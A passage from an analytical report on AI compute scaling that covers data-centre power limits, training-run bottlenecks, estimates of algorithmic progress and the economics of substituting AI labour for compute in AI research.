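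xAI's first Memphis site shows what on-site turbines can do. When it opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. An H100 needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other overheads are included, so 8 MW would have run fewer than 5,000 of the site's 100,000 or so chips. xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines instead. People living nearby bore some of the cost: Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, cites an analysis that found spikes in nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, after the turbines arrived. For Colossus 2, the company put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster.

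Other developers have made similar plans on a larger scale. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that developers of the biggest proposed AI campuses, at several gigawatts each, intend to build and run their own power supply without any grid connection.

### Chips that wait for power

The number of chips already waiting to be used is hard to establish. In *AI's bottleneck is power*, the blogger ruima reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, thinks the company is short of power rather than chips, because chips sit idle until a building is ready for them. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports on an analysis in which Morgan Stanley warns of a gap between chips sold and the power available to run them, with smaller suppliers most at risk. Neither source names a site or gives the number of idle chips.

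Worldwide totals don't show how many chips are running either, because Epoch AI calculated its 30 GW figure from the number of chips sold.

### Whether power is a limit or a price

Epoch AI argues that US developers can get around most power shortages by spending more, and that the remaining delays will last months rather than years. Its main reason is that chips cost roughly ten times as much as power in a leading data centre. Even if the price of electricity tripled, power would still cost much less than the chips.

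The numbers for Colossus 2 fit this argument. Running the site at full load for a year would take about 11.6 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $1 billion at 8.7 cents each, the price Epoch AI gave for data centres in 2024. The site cost an estimated $35.8 billion. *GATE* assumes that hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year, which is too fast for the buildings but perhaps not for the chips. At that rate, the whole site would lose almost $900 million in value each month. A month's delay with the chips already on site would therefore waste nearly as much as a year's electricity costs. The owner could pay triple for power for a year and still gain if the site opened two and a half months earlier.

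An owner who expects the delay can take delivery of the chips later, losing the income they would have earned but avoiding the loss in value of idle hardware. Power may also become a larger share of the total cost. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that building and running gas plants would add about 20 per cent to the cost of the chips they powered. It expected this to reach 40 per cent by 2030 because computing per dollar was growing faster than computing per watt.

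Works in Progress takes the opposite view, calling electricity the primary bottleneck on AI's growth. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* urges policymakers to focus on "speed-to-power", or how soon a site can get the electricity its chips need. The largest US grid, PJM, couldn't buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet the demand it expected. The cost of its capacity auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year, while many gigawatts of new plants waited in the queue to connect.

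Works in Progress accepts that America has enough electricity and blames the process of connecting to it. Epoch AI accepts that the process is slow but expects developers to avoid it. They disagree about whether workarounds that have served individual sites can serve the whole industry. One company can get a turbine sooner by outbidding another, but the industry gets more power only when manufacturers make more turbines.

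Epoch AI assumes that US AI data centres might need as much as 100 GW by 2030. Two of the three largest gas turbine makers, GE Vernova and Siemens, plan to produce more than 200 GW of turbines by then for the whole world. US buyers recently accounted for about 40 per cent of revenue at GE Vernova and 20 per cent at Siemens. At those shares, the United States would get 40 to 80 GW. Grid planners count on only about four fifths of a gas plant's capacity at peak demand, and some of the power would go to other users. The two companies' turbines could supply a large part of the 100 GW, but not all of it unless AI companies outbid many other buyers or the makers expand further.

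Solar could add about 40 GW of dependable supply over five years if installation continues at its 2024 rate. The biggest potential source is power that the grid can already produce. Operators build for the few hours when demand peaks, such as during a heatwave, so they usually have spare capacity. Epoch AI cites a study finding that the grid could support another 76 GW of data centres if they cut their yearly use by 0.25 per cent, in partial reductions spread over about 85 hours. Losing 0.25 per cent of a site's computing is a much smaller loss than waiting years for a connection. Getting data centres to guarantee the cuts is harder. PJM proposed a scheme that could make them compulsory if too few sites volunteered, and technology companies objected.

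So far the evidence from individual sites supports Epoch AI's view, since gigawatt campuses have opened despite the queues. It is much less certain that the same methods can supply 100 GW. Epoch AI doubts that flexible demand will work as smoothly at that scale as the study suggests.

### Texas and the limits of paying more

Money helps less when the obstacle is political. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* describes how Texas Democrats and Republicans fought projects they feared would destabilise the grid, pollute the air and use scarce water. The promised benefits are also disputed. Oracle representatives have spoken of 1,000 long-term jobs at Abilene, but Kern cites a Texas Tribune figure of about 100 people to run the campus. Kern also reports that local rents have risen by nearly 50 per cent.

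In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to join ERCOT's grid and paused approval of their connections. The grid operator then delayed its "Batch Zero" review of connection requests (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026). KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that the order could delay about 300 large data centres, though many other projects fell outside it. On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, with no fixed end date (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

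The permit halt lasted eight weeks. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November, and the agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre at its Starbase site. But the agency's permits cover air pollution and stormwater, so resuming them doesn't reopen the queue to connect to the grid. ERCOT plans to report the results of its audit on 10 December, and regulators are due to discuss them a week later. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the next governor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules.

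Eight weeks is short compared with the time it takes to build a data centre. The uncertainty may matter more, because a company must order chips and turbines long before it knows which rules will apply. On-site generation doesn't avoid the problem, since gas turbines need air permits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts continued growth, but lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons why growth might not continue.

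### Stalls and failures inside a run

Even after a site has power, its chips spend much of their time not doing useful calculation. The 40 per cent figure for Llama 3.1 covers the full 72 days, so it accounts for both pauses for repairs and time chips spent waiting for data.

Failures matter more in larger runs because the chips depend on each other. Epoch AI notes that a chip failure can force an entire training run to stop, though operators have managed such stops quite successfully. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a rate chosen here for illustration, a run on 16,000 chips has a failure about every 2.7 hours. If the operators save a copy of the model every half hour and need ten minutes to restart, they lose about 25 minutes per failure, or around 15 per cent of the time.

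A cluster of 160,000 chips of the same quality would have a failure about every 16 minutes. Only one half-hour in six would pass without a failure, so the run would rarely get from one saved copy to the next. The operators would have to save more often, keep spare chips ready, or let the rest of the cluster keep running while they replace the broken chip. Better methods can prevent losses that would otherwise grow with the size of the run, but a company that copied its old setup would get much less from ten times the chips than it expected.

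### How communication limits the size of a run

Adding chips cannot remove the limit set by communication between them. During training, a model processes data in batches and adjusts its internal numbers after each one. The chips can split a batch, but they must finish it before starting the next.

A large model passes each batch through many layers, forwards and then backwards. In the standard design that Epoch AI analysed, each layer involves eight large multiplications in sequence. Each multiplication takes at least 4.5 millionths of a second to run, plus another 9.2 millionths to share the results among eight chips in a server. One layer therefore takes at least about 110 millionths of a second.

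If the model has 1,000 layers, a batch takes at least 0.11 seconds, so a nine-month run can fit about 210 million batches. Epoch AI assumes batches of 60 million tokens (words and word fragments), so the model could train on about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ tokens. Under a standard rule for matching a model's size to its data, that run would use roughly 5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Real runs of that size would also need messages between servers, which travel more slowly. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI estimates that each layer would take 400 millionths of a second and that the largest possible run would use about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Developers could raise the limit with bigger batches, but beyond a certain size, a bigger batch teaches the model little more. Allowing for such uncertainties, Epoch AI puts the limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

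Moving data in and out of the chips may limit training at a smaller scale. According to Longterm Wiki, a separate Epoch AI paper finds that training becomes inefficient above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on current hardware, because moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. Larger runs are still possible, but utilisation falls and each further FLOP costs more.

Linking several data centres can ease a local shortage of power, and the distance between them is a minor problem. In a fibre loop of 11,000 kilometres, the sites would need about 0.11 seconds to exchange an update, which still allows a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP in 300 days. The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. With one present-day network switch at each site, sharing an update for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds and limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Companies can install more switches and fibre, and Epoch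 AI expects links by 2030 to support runs at least ten times that size. In a summary of another of its studies, Epoch AI outlines a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

### Checking the 2024 forecast

Epoch AI used these calculations to forecast how large a training run could be in 2030. It estimated each constraint separately:

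| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times the size of Llama 3.1's, would probably be feasible, and that power would likely be the first constraint and chips the second.

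Power has grown faster than the study assumed. It projected that AI data centres in the United States would grow from about 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, which implies about 6.5 GW by the end of 2025. The AI chips sold worldwide by then account for 30 GW, and the US share would be 15 GW if the country has half of the world's AI capacity, as Epoch AI assumed in a later projection. Some of those chips may not have been running yet, but the gap is large. Ostrovsky now gives 100 GW for 2030 if the trend continues. A single campus also reached 1 GW, the bottom of the study's range, four years early.

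The study estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW. It multiplied the 27 MW that Llama 3.1 used by 5,000, then divided by 24 to allow for chips four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers that halve the power needed, and runs three times as long. As a rough check, Colossus 2 could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation in 216 days, three times as long as the Llama run. Reaching the target would take about twelve such sites with today's chips. If efficiency keeps improving by 40 per cent a year until 2030, the run would need about 4 GW, the power of just over three such sites.

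The study projected that chip production would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that new computing power has grown 2.5-fold a year. If chips improve by 40 per cent a year, the number produced has grown by almost 80 per cent a year, in the upper part of the projected range. The study also correctly identified packaging and memory as tighter constraints than the processors themselves, and the memory shortage of 2026 has been at least as disruptive as the queues for power.

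The forecast for data rests on weaker assumptions. The study estimated that the text on the public web could support a training run of up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of its target. A larger run would be possible only if images and video were useful substitutes for text, or if models could generate good training data for other models. Epoch AI left model-generated data out of its estimates because the evidence was mixed. It calculated that generating the data might take about as much compute as the training itself, which would double the total compute needed.

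Training runs have grown more slowly than the supply of computing power would allow. If they had grown fourfold each year since Llama 3.1, they would have reached about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2026, but Ostrovsky gives a round figure of around 10²⁶ for recent leading models. Colossus 2 could complete even the larger run in about eight days at 40 per cent utilisation. Developers also need computing power for experiments and customers, and Epoch AI observes that they now rely less on one very large run at a single site.

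## What scaling and algorithm studies show about turning compute into capability

Models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ greatly in capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, with the company's much newer gpt-oss-20b. Both took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. To forecast what more chips will achieve, researchers have to separate this kind of improvement from the effect of compute. Their estimates of how fast it happens range from about twofold to 60-fold a year.

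### What ten times the compute buys

A language model trains by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss measures how far its predictions are from the actual text, so a lower loss is better. As training compute T grows, loss usually falls along a smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law:

loss = L₀ + a·T^(−b)

L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and a and b are constants fitted to data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates L₀ at 1.9 and b at 0.093 for small modern models. With these values, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19 per cent of the remaining loss above 1.9. The 2022 study behind the widely used "Chinchilla" scaling law used different data and estimated b at 0.154, which would raise the reduction to 30 per cent.

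A lower loss doesn't show whether a model can now fix a software bug, so researchers also relate compute to benchmark scores. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because the best models soon score near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assigns a capability to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark. A model scores 50 per cent when the two are equal, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. The scale draws on 1,324 scores from 179 models and allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

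*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a regression of ECI on the natural logarithm of training compute, with a slope of about 6.5:

ECI ≈ 6.5·ln(T) + constant

A tenfold increase in compute is associated with a gain of about 15 points, and a doubling with about 4.5. One point, the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, corresponds to about 17 per cent more compute. If a company gains 15 points by increasing its training budget from $100 million to $1 billion, gaining another 15 requires a budget of $10 billion at the same prices.

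The slope may overstate the effect of compute alone. Models trained with more compute are usually also newer and built with better algorithms, so a regression across models from different years can attribute some of the gains from those algorithms to compute.

### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

AI researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the rise in capability that training compute can't explain, just as economists often measure technological progress as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital can't explain.

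Ho and colleagues first looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the four models in each generation at different sizes but with the same methods and data, so differences in capability within a generation should mostly reflect compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in ln(T), where T is training compute. They then subtracted this effect of compute from the scores of the best models over time. The remainder rose by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

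The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year in total. Subtracting 0.297 leaves about 0.25 for compute, which corresponds to 4.5-fold annual growth in compute. That is within the fourfold to fivefold annual growth in training compute that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites.

The sixfold estimate depends heavily on which Llama models the calculation uses. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold annual gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give 20-fold. Capability rose less with compute among the Llama 3.1 models, so algorithms must account for more of the historical improvement. Ho and colleagues don't know why that generation differs. Their full range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

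A remainder also includes everything else the calculation omits or gets wrong. If developers improve their data, tune their models to popular benchmarks or use more compute than outsiders think, the result looks like algorithmic progress. Errors in the compute estimates are a growing problem because developers have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing a fixed target. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But this only measures the reduction in training time for matching a weak old model, which may not reflect progress on today's much larger ones.

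### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) produced the best-known estimate of how fast algorithms improve. They fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5 times a year, using a different measure of capability called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, developed the measure using mainly software tasks.

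MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. It calculates how quickly the least compute used to reach a capability level falls after a model first reaches that level.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | About 3 times | Historical progress in pretraining, 2012–2023 |
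| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | About 3.5 times | Training compute needed for a given time horizon |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | About 6 times (range 1 to 50) | Training compute needed for a given combined benchmark score, among the best models |
| Epoch AI (2026) | About 10 times (80 per cent interval 2 to 50) | One researcher's best guess for all training, including post-training |
| MIRI (2025) | 16 to 60 times | Catching up with a capability that another model already has, 2023–2025 |

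Part of the difference comes from what counts as training. Pretraining is the long first stage, when a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems. Post-training has improved a great deal, but there isn't enough public information about how much compute it uses to measure a trend. Epoch AI tried to include post-training in its tenfold figure, which makes the figure more relevant to current models but also more dependent on judgement.

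MIRI's figures are so high because they reflect catching up with existing models rather than advancing the frontier. A developer trying to match an existing model knows the goal is achievable, and can train a smaller model on the larger one's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original BERT model's capability with 3 per cent of its training compute. The developer of the world's best model has no stronger model to copy. MIRI's figures are useful for estimating how soon a smaller company could match today's leaders, but probably exaggerate progress at the frontier.

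The 60-fold figure is uncertain even as a measure of catching up. It is an average across capability levels using weights the author chose, and the median is 16-fold. Newer models also tend to use more inference compute to reason before they answer, which a comparison of training compute leaves out. A comment in the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges that the data exclude proprietary models without good compute estimates, but suggests that including them would raise the result. Overall, MIRI expected 20-fold catch-up progress over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

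The lower estimates have problems too. The 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good algorithms at any given date, but the companies with the most compute may also have the best researchers. Epoch AI reports an argument by Whitfill that, after correcting for this, progress could be as much as nine times slower than the study found.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two more estimates close to threefold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, and *The Price of Progress* estimated about threefold by removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware from falling AI prices. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* used the cost of running models rather than training them, and the two can improve at different speeds.

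Over four years, algorithms would become 81 times as efficient if efficiency tripled each year, and 10,000 times as efficient if it grew tenfold each year. A rate between the two seems plausible for the frontier, but the evidence doesn't narrow the range much further.

### Testing the algorithms one at a time

If algorithms became ten times as efficient every year, they would be a million times as efficient after six years. Epoch AI doubts that design differences between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, could explain a gain that large. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of such gains by training small models with and without particular innovations.

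They started with the LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The Transformer, which replaced it, can compare all the tokens in a passage directly.

The researchers then varied one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested:

- activation functions, which transform the signals inside the network
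- positional encodings, which record the order of the words
- normalisation, which keeps the network's internal values in a workable range
- optimisers, which decide how to adjust the model after each batch of data
- learning-rate schedules, which set how large those adjustments are at each stage.

Most of these changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Normalisation and optimisers helped most, while the choice between common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them, including the gain from switching to Transformers, predicts a model 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient.

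Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies for some changes they couldn't easily test, including better data and "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each token. These bring the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 study's estimate for 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold, almost 300 times as large.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Much of this gap probably exists because some innovations help large training runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and compared their scaling laws. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4, which takes a larger run.

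They also trained a "Retro Transformer" without four of the improvements made after 2017. Its loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate as the modern version's, so those improvements seem to save about the same percentage of compute at any size.

Another gain that depends on scale came from changing how developers divide compute between the size of the model and the amount of data. An influential 2020 study advised them to use extra compute mostly for larger models. In 2022, the Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow together. The two approaches give similar results for small runs, but the older one wastes more compute as runs get larger.

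Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the level of compute for notable models in 2023, gives the following gains:

| Innovation | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 times |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The first two account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.1-fold a year, while the earlier study's 22,000-fold gain over the same period would be about 2.5-fold a year. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations that the researchers didn't count could explain the remaining difference.

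These results mean that a measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the older algorithm used as the baseline. A company that adopted the Transformer in 2017 and discovered nothing afterwards would still have become more efficient relative to the LSTM every year, as long as its training runs kept growing. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a mixture-of-experts Transformer trained on ever more compute. Its efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

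Small developers have gained much less from better algorithms. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the historical trend in chip density, would give over ten years.

The experiments give good evidence that some gains depend on scale, but the factor of 352 relies on a long extrapolation and could be far off. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the runs to which their results are applied used 10²² FLOP, about a hundred thousand times more. Researchers also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and did little comparable work on LSTMs, so better settings might have improved large LSTMs enough to shrink the gap.

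### When better algorithms need more compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses two formulas to show what this could mean for the future. The usual one treats capability as effective compute, A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is an extreme case in which algorithms only help if there is enough compute to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

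The term min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. At a T of 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, to 100, adds nothing:

| Quality of algorithms (A) | Capability at T = 10 | Capability at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

The better algorithms could still be valuable later. If the company already has an A of 100 and raises its compute from 10 to 100, capability rises a hundredfold. With an A of 10, the same increase raises it only tenfold. In that case, a shortage of chips would hold back the benefits of research even if the research went well.

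A shortage of compute could also make good algorithms harder to find. Josephson's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* describes research suggesting that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and validate. An idea might make small models worse and large ones better, so a lab that ran only small tests would reject it.

But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their employers kept buying more chips. If compute stopped growing, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some university laboratories already do. We can't tell from the past how successful they would be, because compute has grown throughout the period these studies cover.

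Recent progress also doesn't fit the extreme formula well. Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It considers better data a more likely explanation than algorithms that depend on scale. Capability probably depends on both kinds of progress, so a halt in compute growth would slow capability gains without stopping them.

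### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the size of such a slowdown. METR's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while OpenAI's research compute grew at a steady rate. In their forecast, they assume that growth in the time horizon depends on growth in research compute.

In one model, a 1 per cent rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 per cent. Algorithms improve as developers use more compute for experiments. A separate estimate for OpenAI suggests that a 1 per cent rise in experimental compute eventually improves algorithms by about 0.95 per cent.

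If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the logarithm of the time horizon grows about 0.45 × (1 + 0.95), or 0.89, times as fast as the logarithm of compute. When compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches the historical trend. If compute growth slowed to twofold a year, the time horizon would double about every 14 months.

Each doubling after the slowdown would then take seven extra months. A milestone four doublings away would arrive 28 months late, and one eight doublings away, 56 months late. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed.

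Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's spending plans as reported in September 2025, which implied slower compute growth from about 2028. Under those plans, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend suggests. AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

Labour has no effect on algorithmic progress in the model, so its assumptions rule out a software-only acceleration. In the model, a million automated researchers would discover nothing faster unless they also had more compute for experiments. If automated researchers make better use of the existing chips, the delays could be much shorter. When the model includes human staff, halving compute growth reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

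Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with similar slopes in both. But they inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. If the flattening is real, AI could take longer to reach a given time horizon. In a version of the forecast that includes it, AI can complete one-week tasks with 50 per cent reliability seven years late instead of two.

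Other evidence suggests that the seven-year delay could be too pessimistic. Using a method that detects changes in the trend, Ho and colleagues find that the capability of the best models has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. They warn that this method often gives false alarms, but METR's data also suggest that time horizons may have begun doubling every four months around then. If that pace continued until 2028, AI would reach more milestones before compute growth slowed, and the delays would be shorter.

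OpenAI's spending plans may also have changed. The forecast drew on an article headlined "OpenAI's $350 billion computing cost problem", while the more recent report mentioned earlier puts expected spending through 2030 at about $750 billion. The two totals may not cover the same costs, and neither shows how fast compute will grow after 2028, which the forecast depends on.

### How much of the progress is really better data

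Removing duplicate pages from the training data, adding clearer explanations and training the same model again can raise capability with no change in algorithms or compute. Most studies would count that gain as algorithmic progress.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in a 2025 essay that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. According to Epoch AI, part of his evidence is that developers have replaced largely unfiltered web pages in training with carefully processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at tasks developers want their models to do well. Developers also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies data to AI companies, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

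Measurements of pretraining data only partly support this argument. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the creators of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Epoch AI notes that some studies still find very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and model-written data. It concludes that better data and gains from scale both matter, but that neither clearly explains the whole increase.

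Ho, Besiroglu and others argue in their 2024 study that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that better algorithms let a model learn more from the same text. If a new method teaches a model the same skills with half as many tokens, the existing supply of text goes twice as far. It might then be a long time before the web's limited stock of text holds back progress.

Both arguments could be partly right, because they concern different kinds of data. Better algorithms can help a model learn more from existing text, but they can't easily teach it a skill that hardly anyone has written down. Training data could include every accounting textbook and still contain few examples of an accountant working through a disorganised client's files for a week. To teach such skills, a developer has to create the examples or give the model somewhere to practise.

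### Practice environments and their unknown returns

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to turn compute into capability. A model tries a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The task, its tools and the scoring make up an environment. For example, an environment might contain a copy of a company's software with a bug, plus tests that pass only when the model has fixed the bug.

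Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including these environments. This spending shows that the companies expect it to be worthwhile, but not how much capability they get for the money.

The best public evidence on the returns is indirect. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional models to reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, improved capability about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that set a new capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But these gains came with much higher inference costs and reflect the first large-scale use of the method, so they don't show what a company would gain by making ten times as many environments now.

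For pretraining, a developer can use a published scaling law to estimate the benefit of more compute or data before paying for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished and that there are very few estimates of what AI companies spend on data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether returns are steady or already falling.

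There are reasons to expect the supply of environments to grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that filtering web text may bring only a one-time gain, but that companies can keep producing post-training data and may be able to automate more of that work. AI systems could help design new tasks, for example by planting bugs in working software and checking that the tests catch them.

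Turning compute into capability is easiest when a computer can check the answer quickly. A test suite can score a bug fix in seconds, but a manager may need a year to find out whether a hiring decision was good. Developers could therefore make rapid progress in coding and mathematics while other skills improve more slowly. Anthropic's Claude models already do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic has put more effort into coding.

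## Whether AI labour can replace compute in AI research

AI research is largely coding and mathematics, where models improve fastest. An AI company could therefore gain an enormous amount of research labour by running more copies of its own model. But running the copies takes chips, and so does testing research ideas.

Suppose a company's 1,000 researchers share enough chips for 100 large experiments a week. If AI gives the company the labour of 100,000 researchers but no new chips, it can still run only 100 of these experiments a week. The extra labour speeds up progress only if it helps the company learn more from each experiment, use smaller ones or skip some. How far labour can replace compute in this way depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is below one, the supply of chips eventually limits the rate of progress, however much labour the company adds.

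### Where the research compute goes

AI companies already use most of their research compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took about 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The rest went to training that didn't directly produce a public model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate similar proportions for Chinese companies, as do Morrison and colleagues (2026) for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

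OpenAI could have made its final run ten times as large by putting all of that compute into it. The regression in the previous section predicts that the resulting model would have scored about 15 ECI points higher. OpenAI evidently expected to gain more from its experiments, or needed them to make the final run work at all.

These figures don't show how many of the experiments had to be large. The 90 per cent could include quick tests of an idea, big runs that failed and finished models that OpenAI never released. AI researchers might save a lot of compute by avoiding failed runs, but much less if most of the compute goes to tests that nobody can shrink.

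In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75 per cent of AI companies' research spending, and researchers' pay for the rest.

There is no public figure for how much research compute goes to running AI programmers and researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share it uses for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent, and it could still be small.

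### One dataset and two opposite answers

The most direct attempt to measure the elasticity comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They look at how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If companies keep their costs down, the mix should follow

ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ·ln(wage / price of compute)

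where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a year's pay comes to buy ten times as much compute as before. A company with a σ of 0.5 would respond by roughly tripling its compute per employee, while one with a σ of 2 would increase it a hundredfold.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and contain 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Most come from OpenAI and DeepMind, because Anthropic enters only in 2022 and DeepSeek in 2023. Whitfill and Wu measure the price of compute by what cloud providers charged to rent the chips each company was probably using. They take wages from company accounts where possible and otherwise estimate them from job advertisements and salary websites. Their staff numbers include people who do no research.

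The researchers could not observe research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This ratio comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024.

They then estimated σ in two ways:

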